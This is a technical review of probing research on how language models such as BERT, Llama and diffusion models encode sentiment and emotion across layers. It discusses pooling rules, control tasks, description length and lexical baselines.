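Although Chen and colleagues trained the probe only on labels for whole snippets, they could rank individual words by how much closer each was to one anchor than to the other. The Poincaré probe's most positive words include "funky", "lively", "merry" and "dazzling", and its most negative include "stifled", "dissatisfied" and "insignificant". The flat probe's negative list starts with "worthless" and "useless" but also contains "useful" and "equipment", and its positive list starts with "latch", "horne", "testify" and "birth".

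Chen and colleagues judge that the Poincaré lists match human intuition better, which is hard to dispute. Oddly, though, a probe with such a strange list of positive words classifies more than 80% of snippets correctly. Perhaps the words at the extremes are mostly rare, so their positions hardly affect the accuracy.

They also wrote short sentences to see how context shifts the words' embeddings. In "This is a truly awesome movie", the words lie closer to the positive anchor than in "This is a good movie". In "This is not a good movie", all the words move towards the negative anchor, as they do in "This is a bad movie". Even the neutral word "movie" moves, so its embedding must reflect something about the rest of the sentence.

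Chen and colleagues report that the BERT probe fails on a double negation, "I do not mean that movie is not good". The word "not" may simply push the whole sentence towards the negative side, whatever it applies to. This would explain both the failure here and the correct result for "not a good movie", without BERT having to understand negation. The sentence is a poor test, however, because someone who says it is denying having criticized the film, which is not quite the same as praising it.

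Other examples are harder to explain by single words. The probe placed the words of "How can they possibly make a movie like that" on the negative side, although none of them is clearly unfavourable. In "A movie like that is rare", which could be praise or criticism, most words were about equally far from both anchors. Both probes misclassified a real snippet that calls a film an "uplifting drama" and then denies that it is original. Chen and colleagues suggest that the name in the snippet, Antwone Fisher, may have caused the errors.

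These plots of individual sentences show that context can move a word's embedding in the appropriate direction, but not how often it does.

### Whether syntax comes before sentiment

Chen and colleagues trained probes on each layer of the smaller BERT model and found that syntax was easiest to recover around layer 7 and sentiment around layer 9. They take this as evidence that syntax is a scaffold for meaning.

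It is uncertain exactly which layer is the sentiment peak. The Poincaré probe scored 0.7 points higher at layer 9 than at layer 10, a difference of about seven snippets, while the flat probe scored 1.8 points higher at layer 10. With 1,067 test snippets, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. The syntactic peak is also broad. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reports that Hewitt and Manning recovered tree depth most successfully from layers 6 to 9.

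If sentiment does peak later, something in the layers after the syntactic peak makes it easier for the probe to recover. Some sentiment information is available from the start, since the vocabulary alone is enough for about 76% accuracy. A later peak would not show that BERT computes sentiment from syntax. Both could come from the same earlier information, with sentiment taking longer because it has to be gathered from more of the sentence. To show that sentiment depends on syntax, researchers would have to remove the syntactic information around layer 7 while the model is running and check whether sentiment becomes harder to recover at layer 9.

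*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) is a major source of the broader claim that language models process grammar before meaning. The paper compared eight tasks, none of them sentiment. In its results, part-of-speech tagging came first, followed by parsing, semantic roles and coreference. One of its measures, the expected layer, is an average of the layer numbers, each weighted by how much a probe's score improves when the probe gains access to that layer. If a score rises by 20 points at layer 2 and by 10 points at layer 8, the expected layer is (2 × 20 + 8 × 10) / 30 = 4, even though the score did not improve at layer 4.

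Tenney and colleagues had reservations about a strict order because they found that information for the semantic tasks was spread across the whole network and that single sentences could depart from the usual sequence. In one sentence, BERT first classifies "Toronto" as a city and reclassifies it as a sports team only after identifying its role in the sentence. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) similarly reports that part-of-speech information is more spread out than the peak suggests.

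A more serious problem is that the tasks differ in how much text they require. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) reproduced the earlier ordering with seven of the tasks, then sorted the test examples by the number of tokens a prediction has to span. At every length, dependency parsing had a lower expected layer than recognizing names. But parsing appeared to come later when dependencies spanning nine or more tokens were compared with names spanning three to five. Changing only the mix of lengths could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

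This matters for Chen and colleagues' comparison because many edges in a dependency tree join nearby words, while each sentiment label applies to a snippet averaging 21 words. Sentiment might peak later only because its label covers more text. If the comparison used long dependencies and the sentiment of short phrases, the peaks could well move closer together or switch order.

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the evidence that surface, syntactic and semantic knowledge are separated by layer and found it inconclusive. They found stronger regularities when they considered token position as well as layer depth.

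### The order in recent decoders

Most of this debate concerns BERT and its variants, which account for 58% of the results in *The Grammar of Transformers*, a review of 337 studies of syntax by Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026).

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, including Llama 3.1, for the identity of words and their inflection, such as tense or number. Inflection was almost equally easy to recover at every layer, with linear probes scoring between 90% and 100% in English. Word identity was easiest to recover in the first few layers and became harder later. Inflection therefore has no peak that could come before or after the one for sentiment.

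Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) report the closest recent test of the order in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. They used DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter decoder, and about 2,000 short English sentences. They paired each sentence with a paraphrase, and separately with a sentence that had the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. At each layer, they measured how far the two sentences in a pair had the same neighbours among the other sentences, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the nearest neighbours match).

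Pairs with the same grammar scored above 0.7 at every layer when the token vectors were kept in order. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the middle ones, with a clear drop only at the last layer. Two smaller decoders gave broadly similar results, though in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 the high paraphrase scores came earlier and were followed by a dip. Grammatical information is therefore available before meaning, as the older account suggests, but it remains available after meaning appears.

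Neither measure exactly matches those of Chen and colleagues. A sequence of parts of speech is much easier to guess from the words than a dependency tree, which may be why it is available so early. Having the same meaning is a much stricter condition than having the same sentiment, since two favourable reviews can be about different things.

Acevedo and colleagues also tested whether information about grammar and meaning can be separated. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same grammar and removed the component along that average from each sentence's vector. They did the same for meaning, using the average of the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages.

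| Removed from the vectors | Accuracy in identifying the grammatical pattern | Share of sentences whose paraphrase ranks in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Meaning | 85% | 66% |
| Grammar | 10% | 90% |

Removing grammar made paraphrases slightly easier to find, perhaps because paraphrases usually differ in grammar. On the neighbour measure, however, removing grammar made paraphrases less similar, especially in the central layers, while removing meaning hardly affected the similarity of sentences with the same grammar. One would expect this asymmetry if meaning depended partly on syntax, but it does not test whether the model needs syntax to arrive at the meaning, because Acevedo and colleagues removed the grammar from vectors that DeepSeek-V3 had already computed. The model still had access to the grammar while processing the sentence.

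## Sentiment decoding accuracy across layers and tokens

In BERT, Chen and colleagues found sentiment easiest to recover around layers 9 and 10 of 12. In decoders such as Llama, the best layer depends heavily on how researchers combine the token vectors into one. Di Palma and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, training probes at every layer of three Llama models.

### Twelve classifiers and six pooling rules

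Di Palma and colleagues used instruction-tuned models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which have 16, 28 and 32 layers. They tested positive versus negative sentiment on SST-2, Rotten Tomatoes and a sample of 14,000 short IMDB reviews, and the six emotions on 8,000 tweets from the Emotion dataset. The models received only the text, with no question about its sentiment.

The twelve classifiers range from logistic regression to decision trees and small neural networks. Logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a non-linear SVM classified film reviews best from the last token's vector. Like logistic regression, a linear SVM separates the classes with a flat boundary, but it places that boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The more flexible classifiers had little or no advantage, so a linear probe seems to recover most of what any of them could.

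To compare the six pooling rules, suppose a text has three tokens with the vectors (4, −1), (0, 2) and (−1, 5).

| Pooling rule | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of each number over all tokens | (1, 2) |
| Last token | The final token's vector | (−1, 5) |
| Max | Highest value of each number | (4, 5) |
| Min | Lowest value of each number | (−1, −1) |
| Concatenated | Mean, max and min, end to end | (1, 2, 4, 5, −1, −1) |
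| Attention mean | Weighted average that favours tokens with a high average value | (0.7, 2.6) |

Despite its name, the attention mean does not use the model's own attention weights. In an embedding with thousands of numbers, positive and negative values mostly cancel out, so the tokens probably get nearly the same weight. That would explain why the attention mean and the plain mean scored within 0.1 points of each other wherever both were among the best results.

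### The best layer with and without pooling over tokens

The next table gives the highest accuracy Di Palma and colleagues obtained with any rule that combines tokens, and with the last token alone. Layers are in brackets and numbered from 0.

| Dataset | 1B, combined | 1B, last token | 3B, combined | 3B, last token | 8B, combined | 8B, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.50 (10) | 93.52 (8) | 95.94 (5) | 95.22 (13) | 96.05 (3) | 95.33 (14) |
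| IMDB | 94.00 (8) | 90.09 (8) | 95.23 (4) | 91.77 (13) | 95.79 (4) | 92.73 (11) |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 89.39 (8) | 87.89 (8) | 90.90 (3) | 89.49 (13) | 92.03 (9) | 91.83 (14) |
| Emotion | 78.80 (1) | 68.30 (7) | 82.20 (1) | 69.40 (4) | 86.85 (0) | 68.85 (4) |

Di Palma and colleagues conclude that positive and negative sentiment is concentrated in the middle layers. The last-token results support this for all three models and all three film datasets, but the combined results support it only for the smallest model. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the best layers were 3 to 5 of 28.

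In the 8-billion-parameter model, no layer is clearly best in the combined results. On SST-2, concatenated pooling scored 96.05% at layer 3 and 95.99% at layer 14, a difference of one sentence out of 1,821 in the test set. On IMDB, the early and middle layers differ by 0.03 points, and on Rotten Tomatoes, layers 9 and 14 tie.

Such small differences are even less informative because of how the researchers chose the best layer. They list a training set and a test set for each task but no separate set for choosing among probes, so they apparently picked the layer with the highest test accuracy. Twelve classifiers, six pooling rules and 32 layers allow up to 2,304 combinations per dataset, so the highest accuracy is probably due partly to chance. This probably inflates the accuracies by no more than a point or so, but that is far more than the gap between layers 3 and 14.

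Di Palma and colleagues also built a practical classifier by keeping only the layers up to the best one and attaching a probe. For SST-2, this reduced the GPU memory of the 8-billion-parameter model from 15.4 to 3.2 gigabytes, roughly what the first four layers would need. Yet they report that the shortened model has 3.5 billion parameters, which would correspond to about fourteen layers. It is therefore unclear from these figures whether the best layer is early or in the middle.

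The most likely reason pooling changes where accuracy peaks is that a decoder has to move information to the last token. A review might read "A warm, funny film that I will watch again." By layer 3, the vectors for "warm" and "funny" may already show that these words are favourable, and a probe that combines all tokens can read them directly. The full stop starts with the same vector in every review. Its vector can reflect "warm" only after attention has moved that information there, which may take several layers. The peak in the middle layers could therefore show where sentiment reaches the last token, even if it was readable at other tokens much earlier.

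The results by text length fit this explanation. In all three models, combining tokens raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points on IMDB, which has the longest texts, but by at most 1.5 points on the other two film datasets. The concatenated vector is three times the size of the last token's vector, which might also help. But size can't be the whole reason, because the plain mean is the same size as the last token's vector and still beat it by 3.9 points on IMDB in the smallest model.

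### Why emotions seem to be at layer 0

Di Palma and colleagues use "layer 0" to mean the output of the first layer, rather than the lookup-table vectors that exist before the model has processed any context. They report that the 8-billion-parameter model has 743 million parameters when cut off at layer 0, which equals the lookup table (525 million) plus one full layer (218 million). Each token has therefore had one chance to take in information from earlier tokens.

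At this layer, a linear SVM on the concatenated vector identified 86.85% of the emotions correctly. The best last-token result was 68.85%, at layer 4. This 18-point gap is much too large to come from picking whichever combination happened to score highest by chance.

Vocabulary is the most plausible explanation. The tweets were labelled automatically from their hashtags, and words such as "furious" or "terrified" probably reveal many of the labels. After one layer, each vector still mostly reflects its own word, and max and min pooling let a single telling word stand out. Decision-tree methods, which classify by checking whether particular numbers exceed a threshold, did especially well with max pooling, and one scored 86.55% at layer 0.

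Larger models were more accurate with combined tokens but not with the last token alone, where accuracy stayed between 68% and 70%. Since the best combined results came from layers 0 and 1, the larger models' advantage can't come from having more layers. But their vectors are wider, with 12,288 numbers in a concatenated vector for the largest model and 6,144 for the smallest.

The last token's low score may reflect what the model is about to predict. A bare tweet doesn't prompt the model to state its emotion, so the final vector may mostly contain other information. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) tested this idea in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* to explain why Di Palma and colleagues had located emotions in early layers while Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) had located them in the middle. Maheswaran and Desarkar used the same tweets and 8-billion-parameter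 model, varied the text before the tweet, and trained a logistic regression probe on the last token at every layer.

| Input | Layer 0 | Best layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet alone | 49% | 57% (3, 4, 6 and 7) | 54% |
| Short question about the emotion, then tweet | 44% | 81% (25–27) | 79% |
| Longer request to infer the emotion, then tweet | 48% | 58% (5–9) | 56% |
| Question with two answered examples, then tweet | 43% | 78% (24–26) | 75% |

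The short question moved the peak from the early layers to the late ones and raised it by 24 points. Maheswaran and Desarkar infer that emotion information persists to the end when it helps predict the next token, and that other information can replace it when it doesn't. This seems right but incomplete, because the longer request also asked for the emotion and made almost no difference. They included the longer request to rule out prompt length as an explanation, which it does. But it also means that asking for the emotion isn't enough to produce the effect, and it is unclear why only the short question did.

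Even the best of these results is below the 86.85% that Di Palma and colleagues got at layer 0 by combining tokens. The two studies also report different best last-token accuracies for the tweet alone, 57% and 68.85%. Di Palma and colleagues tuned their classifiers, while Maheswaran and Desarkar used fixed settings, which may account for some of the difference.

The other datasets in the 2026 study show that emotion words are not the only source of information. One contains people's descriptions of events in their lives, and a second version of it masks the explicit emotion words. With no question in the prompt, masking lowered the best accuracy from 73% to 67%, while chance was 17%. On artificial scenarios written to evoke one strong emotion without naming it, accuracy was 97% at layer 13 and still 95% at the last layer. Clearly expressed emotion can thus remain readable at the last token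 even when the prompt doesn't ask about it.

Their results for dialogues are harder to believe. Accuracy reached 100% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and, by layer 2, in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, while three smaller models never exceeded 75%. People often disagree about the emotion in a conversation, so a perfect score suggests a flaw in the data, such as test dialogues that also appear in the training set.

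### Attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and neurons

Maheswaran and Desarkar also trained probes on the attention and feed-forward outputs that each layer adds to the residual stream. With the short question, the best accuracy on the tweets was 81% for both the residual stream and the attention outputs, and 80% for the feed-forward outputs. Neither part of the layer stands out as the place where the model represents emotion.

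The difference is larger when the prompt contains no question. At layer 25, probe accuracy was 68% on the attention output but only 52% on the residual stream after that layer. Emotion information had therefore reached the last token, but the other terms in the residual stream apparently made it harder to decode.

Single neurons, meaning individual numbers computed inside the feed-forward part, were much less consistent. For each dataset, Maheswaran and Desarkar found roughly 100 to 300 neurons per layer that responded selectively to emotions. Only about 10 to 20 per layer were the same in every dataset, and this fell to fewer than 10 without the question, so the shared neurons may partly respond to the question. Some neurons in the early layers responded to anger, joy and sadness alike.

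### Seven emotion classes in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2

In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) used far more data, about 400,000 Reddit-style texts in seven classes (six emotions and neutral). They trained small neural networks on the last token at five depths.

| Depth | Qwen3, 4B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 72.1% | 77.6% |
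| 75% | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| Last layer | 78.8% | 76.7% |

Zhang and Zhong use the lookup table itself as layer 0, and they apparently read the last token of a chat template, which is the same for every text. That token's lookup-table vector therefore can't contain any information about the emotion, which would explain why the first row is at chance level even though Di Palma and colleagues found high accuracy at layer 0.

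The later rows do differ from the earlier study. Di Palma and colleagues found that last-token accuracy on tweets peaked at layer 4 in the same Llama model, whereas here it peaks halfway through the layers and then hardly falls. The chat template may be the reason, because a model about to reply to an angry message can use the anger to choose its reply, much as the short question made emotion relevant in the 2026 study. Llama's accuracy at the last layer was 71.5% without the template, about 5 points lower than with it.

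Qwen3-32B supplied the labels, so all of these accuracies measure agreement with another language model. Qwen3-32B also rewrote or invented many of the texts to express a given emotion, which probably makes them easier to classify than ordinary comments.

### Probes compared with prompts

Both studies also prompted the models directly for a label. On SST-2, the smallest Llama model labeled at most 72.1% of the examples correctly, whereas a probe on its vectors scored 94.5%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 93.4% and 96.05%. Zhang and Zhong found a similar pattern in Qwen3, where the probe's lead shrank from 21 points in the smallest model to 2 points in the largest tested. Small models seem to encode information about sentiment and emotion that they often fail to output as a label, while larger models can output most of it.

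However, the comparison favours the probes, because they learn from thousands of labelled examples, while Di Palma and colleagues' prompts contained at most two for film reviews and six for emotions. This difference matters most for the tweets, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored at most 56% when prompted. A probe can learn from the training set which kinds of tweet tend to carry the hashtags for "love" rather than "joy", but six examples in a prompt provide almost no information about this. The 31-point gap therefore overstates how much information about emotion the model encodes but leaves out of its answers.

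High probe accuracy does not depend on a large decoder either. DeBERTa, an encoder with 418 million parameters, reached 95.99% on SST-2 and 87.65% on the tweets after fine-tuning.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a text with all or most of its tokens hidden, and fills them in over many steps. Each position can attend to positions on both sides, unlike in an ordinary decoder. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, probed four of these models for the sentiment of IMDB reviews and the topic of news articles (four classes). They hid half of the tokens in each text, averaged the vectors and trained a logistic regression at each layer.

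| Model | Layers | Sentiment, layer 0 | Sentiment, best layer | Sentiment, last layer | Topic, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, 124M | 12 | 80.9% | 84.7% (8) | 84.4% | 79.1% (11) |
| SEDD, 124M | 12 | 81.5% | 83.2% (11) | 83.2% | not given |
| Dream, 7B | 28 | 88.5% | 98.2% (17) | 98.0% | 95.3% (23) |
| LLaDA, 8B | 32 | 86.4% | 98.1% (23) | 97.9% | 95.7% (28) |

Every model scores above 80% at layer 0 with half of the words hidden. In three of the models, accuracy then rises and levels off, so the exact peak means little. In SEDD, accuracy first drops to about 78% and recovers only in the upper half of the layers.

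LLaDA has the same basic architecture as Llama, but its accuracy climbs by almost 12 points and peaks at layer 23, while Llama's combined accuracy on IMDB peaked at layer 4. Both studies pooled tokens, so pooling can't explain this difference, but the hidden tokens might. Their positions start with no sentiment information, and the average improves as the model infers the missing tokens from the remaining text.

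The method may also have inflated the scores. Zhou and colleagues made three versions of each text by hiding different tokens, but they do not say whether they kept all three together when they split the data for training and testing. A probe could therefore have been tested on reviews it was trained on, with different tokens hidden. Dream and LLaDA score about 98% with half of the text hidden, which is suspicious because the best Llama result on complete reviews is 95.8%.

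Decoding accuracy peaked at a later layer for topic than for sentiment in all three models with figures for both. Zhou and colleagues suggest that topic is a more global property and so needs deeper processing. But single words such as "goalkeeper" or "shareholders" often reveal a topic, and the two tasks differ in their texts and number of classes. The order was reversed during generation in MDLM, where the internal features associated with topic completed half of their growth within the first 2% of the steps, and those associated with sentiment within the first 23%. The order across layers therefore need not match the order in which a model settles the properties of a text.

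### Where sentiment is easiest to read and where the model computes it

It is tempting to read a peak at layer 14 as the point where the model works out the sentiment. Information theory gives a simple reason for caution. Let H(l) stand for the vectors of all tokens after layer l, and S for the sentiment label. Since each layer computes its output entirely from the vectors it receives,

I(S; H(l + 1)) ≤ I(S; H(l))

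where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Taken together, the vectors after layer 14 can't contain more information about sentiment than those after layer 3, or even than the original words. An ideal reader with access to every token would do at least as well at the earlier layer.

Actual probes don't use all the information in a layer, so their accuracy can rise in later layers for two reasons. The model may move information to the token that the probe reads, as seems to happen with the last token in Llama. It may also change the form of the information. Suppose that an early layer encodes two numbers, a and n, where a is 1 for a favourable adjective and −1 for an unfavourable one, and n is −1 if the adjective is negated and 1 if it is not. The sentiment is a × n. A linear probe on (a, n) can classify at most three of the four cases correctly.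 If a later layer computes the product, a linear probe can classify all four correctly, even though a and n already determined the sentiment.

In this example, the model computes something between the two layers, and the increase in accuracy shows where. Accuracy could still peak later, for instance if other information in the vector fades. A rise in accuracy is therefore better evidence of computation than a peak, provided that the information hasn't just moved from another token.

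Measured accuracy also depends on the decoding method. Xue, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding the Hidden State of Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of tweets, then sorted each layer's vectors into two clusters without labels. On short tweets, the clusters matched the sentiment labels only 50% to 55% of the time in layers 1 to 9, but about 80% of the time in layer 12. Clustering finds the most prominent grouping, which in early layers could be tweet length or topic, so it would miss sentiment information that a trained probe might recover. Fine-tuning also trains the model to make sentiment prominent in the final layer, so this late rise is weak evidence about models without such training.

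The layers where probes decode sentiment most accurately may not be the best ones for changing a model's output. Zhou and colleagues adjusted sentiment features in MDLM at various layers while it generated text. Adjustments at layers 5 to 7 changed the share of positive texts by 74 percentage points, compared with 60 at layers 9 to 11, where the probes were slightly more accurate. This doesn't prove that MDLM computes sentiment at layers 5 to 7, because an earlier change also has more layers left in which to take effect.

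## Controls that separate the model from the probe and the words

Probes on Llama's embeddings classify up to 96% of SST-2 sentences correctly, but that accuracy may not all come from how Llama processes sentiment. The probe may have learned the task from its own training data, or the words alone may be enough to predict the label. The dataset may also contain patterns that predict the label without expressing an opinion. Testing these explanations requires different controls, and a probe can pass one control but fail another.

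### Control tasks and selectivity

With enough training data, a probe could learn a task even if the language model encodes nothing useful about it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this ability by giving probes a task with arbitrary answers. The real task was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever that word occurred. If "film" was assigned the adverb tag, it had that tag in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags only by recognizing each word from its embedding and memorizing its tag.

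Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On the first contextual layer of ELMo, Hewitt and Liang obtained:

linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

neural network with one hidden layer: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the network probe can memorize arbitrary tags for most words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off units during training, did not improve selectivity.

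Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. ELMo's second layer had an accuracy of 96.6%, slightly lower than the first layer's, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so a probe there may rely more on word identity.

It is less clear that researchers should choose probes for high selectivity. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out that the best way to solve the control task is to memorize a list. They argue that choosing probes this way therefore favours those that memorize badly, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a similar control task, even though other tests had suggested that it learned little by itself. Embeddings encode word identity,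 so control accuracy depends on them as well as on the probe.

### Why sentence sentiment needs a different control

Random tags suit part-of-speech probes because they test for the most likely shortcut, which is memorizing a tag for each word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb without considering its role in the sentence. The same words occur in the training and test sets, so a probe can reuse the tags it memorized.

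Whole reviews rarely recur, so if each review gets a random label, nothing a probe memorizes in training helps with new reviews. Even a very powerful probe should score about 50%, and selectivity then equals accuracy minus 50 points, whatever the probe's capacity. Yet *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a control task as one with random labels. Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, likewise calculate selectivity from shuffled labels, though their probe classifies whole texts. Shuffling usefully checks the chance level, but it doesn't measure the probe's capacity to memorize, as Hewitt and Liang's control does.

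An alternative control would give every word a random score and label each review by the total, to test how well the probe can memorize an arbitrary word list. But word sentiment isn't arbitrary, and a language model may well encode that "superb" is favourable, so a probe could do badly on the random list and still classify real reviews just by adding up the sentiment of their words.

A control works better when it targets the specific shortcut a probe could use to predict the label. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a vector from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with vectors from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among vectors from the same position. All 50 main probes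 beat this control, so they detected something besides position.

The equivalent control for sentiment would group reviews that a word-count classifier scores alike and shuffle the labels within each group. A probe that beat this control would have to use something the word counts miss.

### Measuring effort by description length

Accuracy also hides how hard a probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by treating the probe as a way to compress the labels. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the embeddings of 1,000 reviews, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first 100 at one bit each. Both then train the same probe on those 100 and use its predictions to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length in bits is

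L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(y | h)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of classes, and the sum runs over all later labels. The term p(y | h) is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct label y from the embedding h.

Suppose we send the remaining labels in blocks of 300 and 600. With embeddings from layer A, the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 after training on 100 examples and 0.9 after 400, so the total is 100 + 97 + 91 = 288 bits. With layer B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.9, and the total is 100 + 221 + 91 = 412 bits. The total is lower for layer A because its embeddings make the labels easier to learn, even though the two probes end up equally good.

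Voita and Titov applied this method to Hewitt and Liang's two tasks, using a neural network with two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags (kilobits) | Length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

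On the context-free vectors, the probe is more accurate for the random tags than for the real ones, but it needs a much longer code for them. A second method, which counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights, gave similar results, with 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. Description length was also more stable than accuracy across ten probe settings. It was shorter for the real tags in all ten, while accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight.

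The measure also works for sentence sentiment, since it does not require words or texts to recur. But it can't detect a probe that relies on vocabulary, because favourable words are an easy pattern to learn and so also shorten the code.

### Whether embeddings can contain more than the text

Pimentel and colleagues question what probes measure in the first place. They start from the limit on mutual information that also applies from one layer to the next. The embeddings after layer l can't contain more information about the sentiment label S than the text X does:

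I(S; X) ≥ I(S; H(l))

The two sides are equal if no two texts have the same embeddings, because one could then, in principle, reconstruct the text from them. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because embeddings are long lists of real numbers, though they ignore the limited precision of computers. On this view, we know before training any probe that BERT's embeddings contain exactly as much information about sentiment as the review itself. An untrained network would usually preserve all of that information too.

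Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to estimate mutual information should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. They also conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but nothing about BERT, so they recommend studying how easily a probe can extract information.

Their own experiments show why ease matters. In theory, BERT's embeddings can't contain less information about parts of speech than context-free word vectors, but the estimates were higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish they were 4.2% lower. They attribute such negative results to probes trained on limited data. For the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, the estimates were higher for BERT in every language, by up to 12%.

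The replies accept the inequality but replace mutual information with a quantity that takes account of the reader's limits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers:

I_V(H → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | H)

Here H_V(S | H) is the lowest average number of bits per label that any predictor in V can achieve from the embeddings, and H_V(S) is the lowest average without them. Computation can increase this quantity. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the example of an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version but is useless to a reader without the key. They argue that BERT's computation similarly makes information more usable.

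Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revise the 2020 argument to account for how much data the probe has seen. With little data, BERT's long vectors can make predictions worse because the probe overfits. With unlimited data, their measure approaches mutual information if the probe is flexible enough to represent the true relationship, and Xu and colleagues' quantity if it is not.

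I find the replies convincing, since nobody trains a linear probe to learn whether a review contains its own sentiment.

The accuracy of a sentiment probe measures how accessible sentiment is to that type of probe with that much training data. Comparisons between layers or models are therefore fair only if they use the same type of probe and the same amount of training data.

### How much the words give away

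A lexical baseline shows what a classifier can achieve from vocabulary alone. The usual choice is TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives less weight to those that occur in many texts. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, compared such a baseline with a probe for ten emotions in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They used 4,000 short descriptions of situations, such as "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball", labeled "angry". They averaged the token vectors at each layer, trained logistic regression on 80% of the texts, and chose the layer without looking at the test set.

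| Method | Accuracy on held-out texts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on lookup-table vectors | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The probe scores 53.6 points above chance, but word counts alone account for 44.6 of those points. The remaining 9 are too many to be explained by sampling error in a test set of 800 texts. They are also unlikely to come only from Llama's information about synonyms, because the lookup-table vectors should contain some of that information and did no better than TF-IDF. Still, the layers could improve the vectors of individual words without combining them into a meaning for the whole sentence. Running each word through the model separately and averaging the results would help test this.

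Results for pairs of emotions, where chance is 50%, show where the embeddings help:

| Pair | Probe | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid, terrified | 60.3% | 61.4% |
| Angry, furious | 60.9% | 57.2% |
| Sad, hopeful | 97.5% | 88.1% |
| Furious, grateful | 98.0% | 87.5% |

The probe is no better than TF-IDF at distinguishing "afraid" from "terrified", but it makes only about a fifth as many errors on the two pairs that contrast a positive emotion with a negative one. That is encouraging for sentiment, although Bollepally and colleagues give no lookup-table scores for these pairs.

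Subtracting one accuracy from another can mislead if the embeddings and the words contain different parts of the information. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing avoids this by giving the words to both probes. One probe receives the context-free vector B together with the contextual embedding H, and the other receives B together with zeros:

gain from context = performance(B, H) − performance(B, 0)

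On SST-2, the first contextual layer of ELMo added 0.17 bits per label to what a linear probe could get from the words, and the second added 0.13. A label with two equally common values carries at most one bit. Simple subtraction gave nearly the same results, 0.18 and 0.13, so the contextual layers seem to have kept the word-level sentiment that a linear probe can use. Conditioning on the words made no difference to sentiment results for RoBERTa either. For parts of speech, however, it showed that contextual information lasts into deeper layers than subtraction suggests.

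### Untrained models

A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, but its output still reflects the input words. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's context-free vectors through such a network, and a linear probe on the output tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. The gap in selectivity was larger, with 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. On their version of the tagging task, Voita and Titov also found a larger gap between random and trained networks in description length (294 and 192 kilobits) than in accuracy (95.7% and 97.8%).

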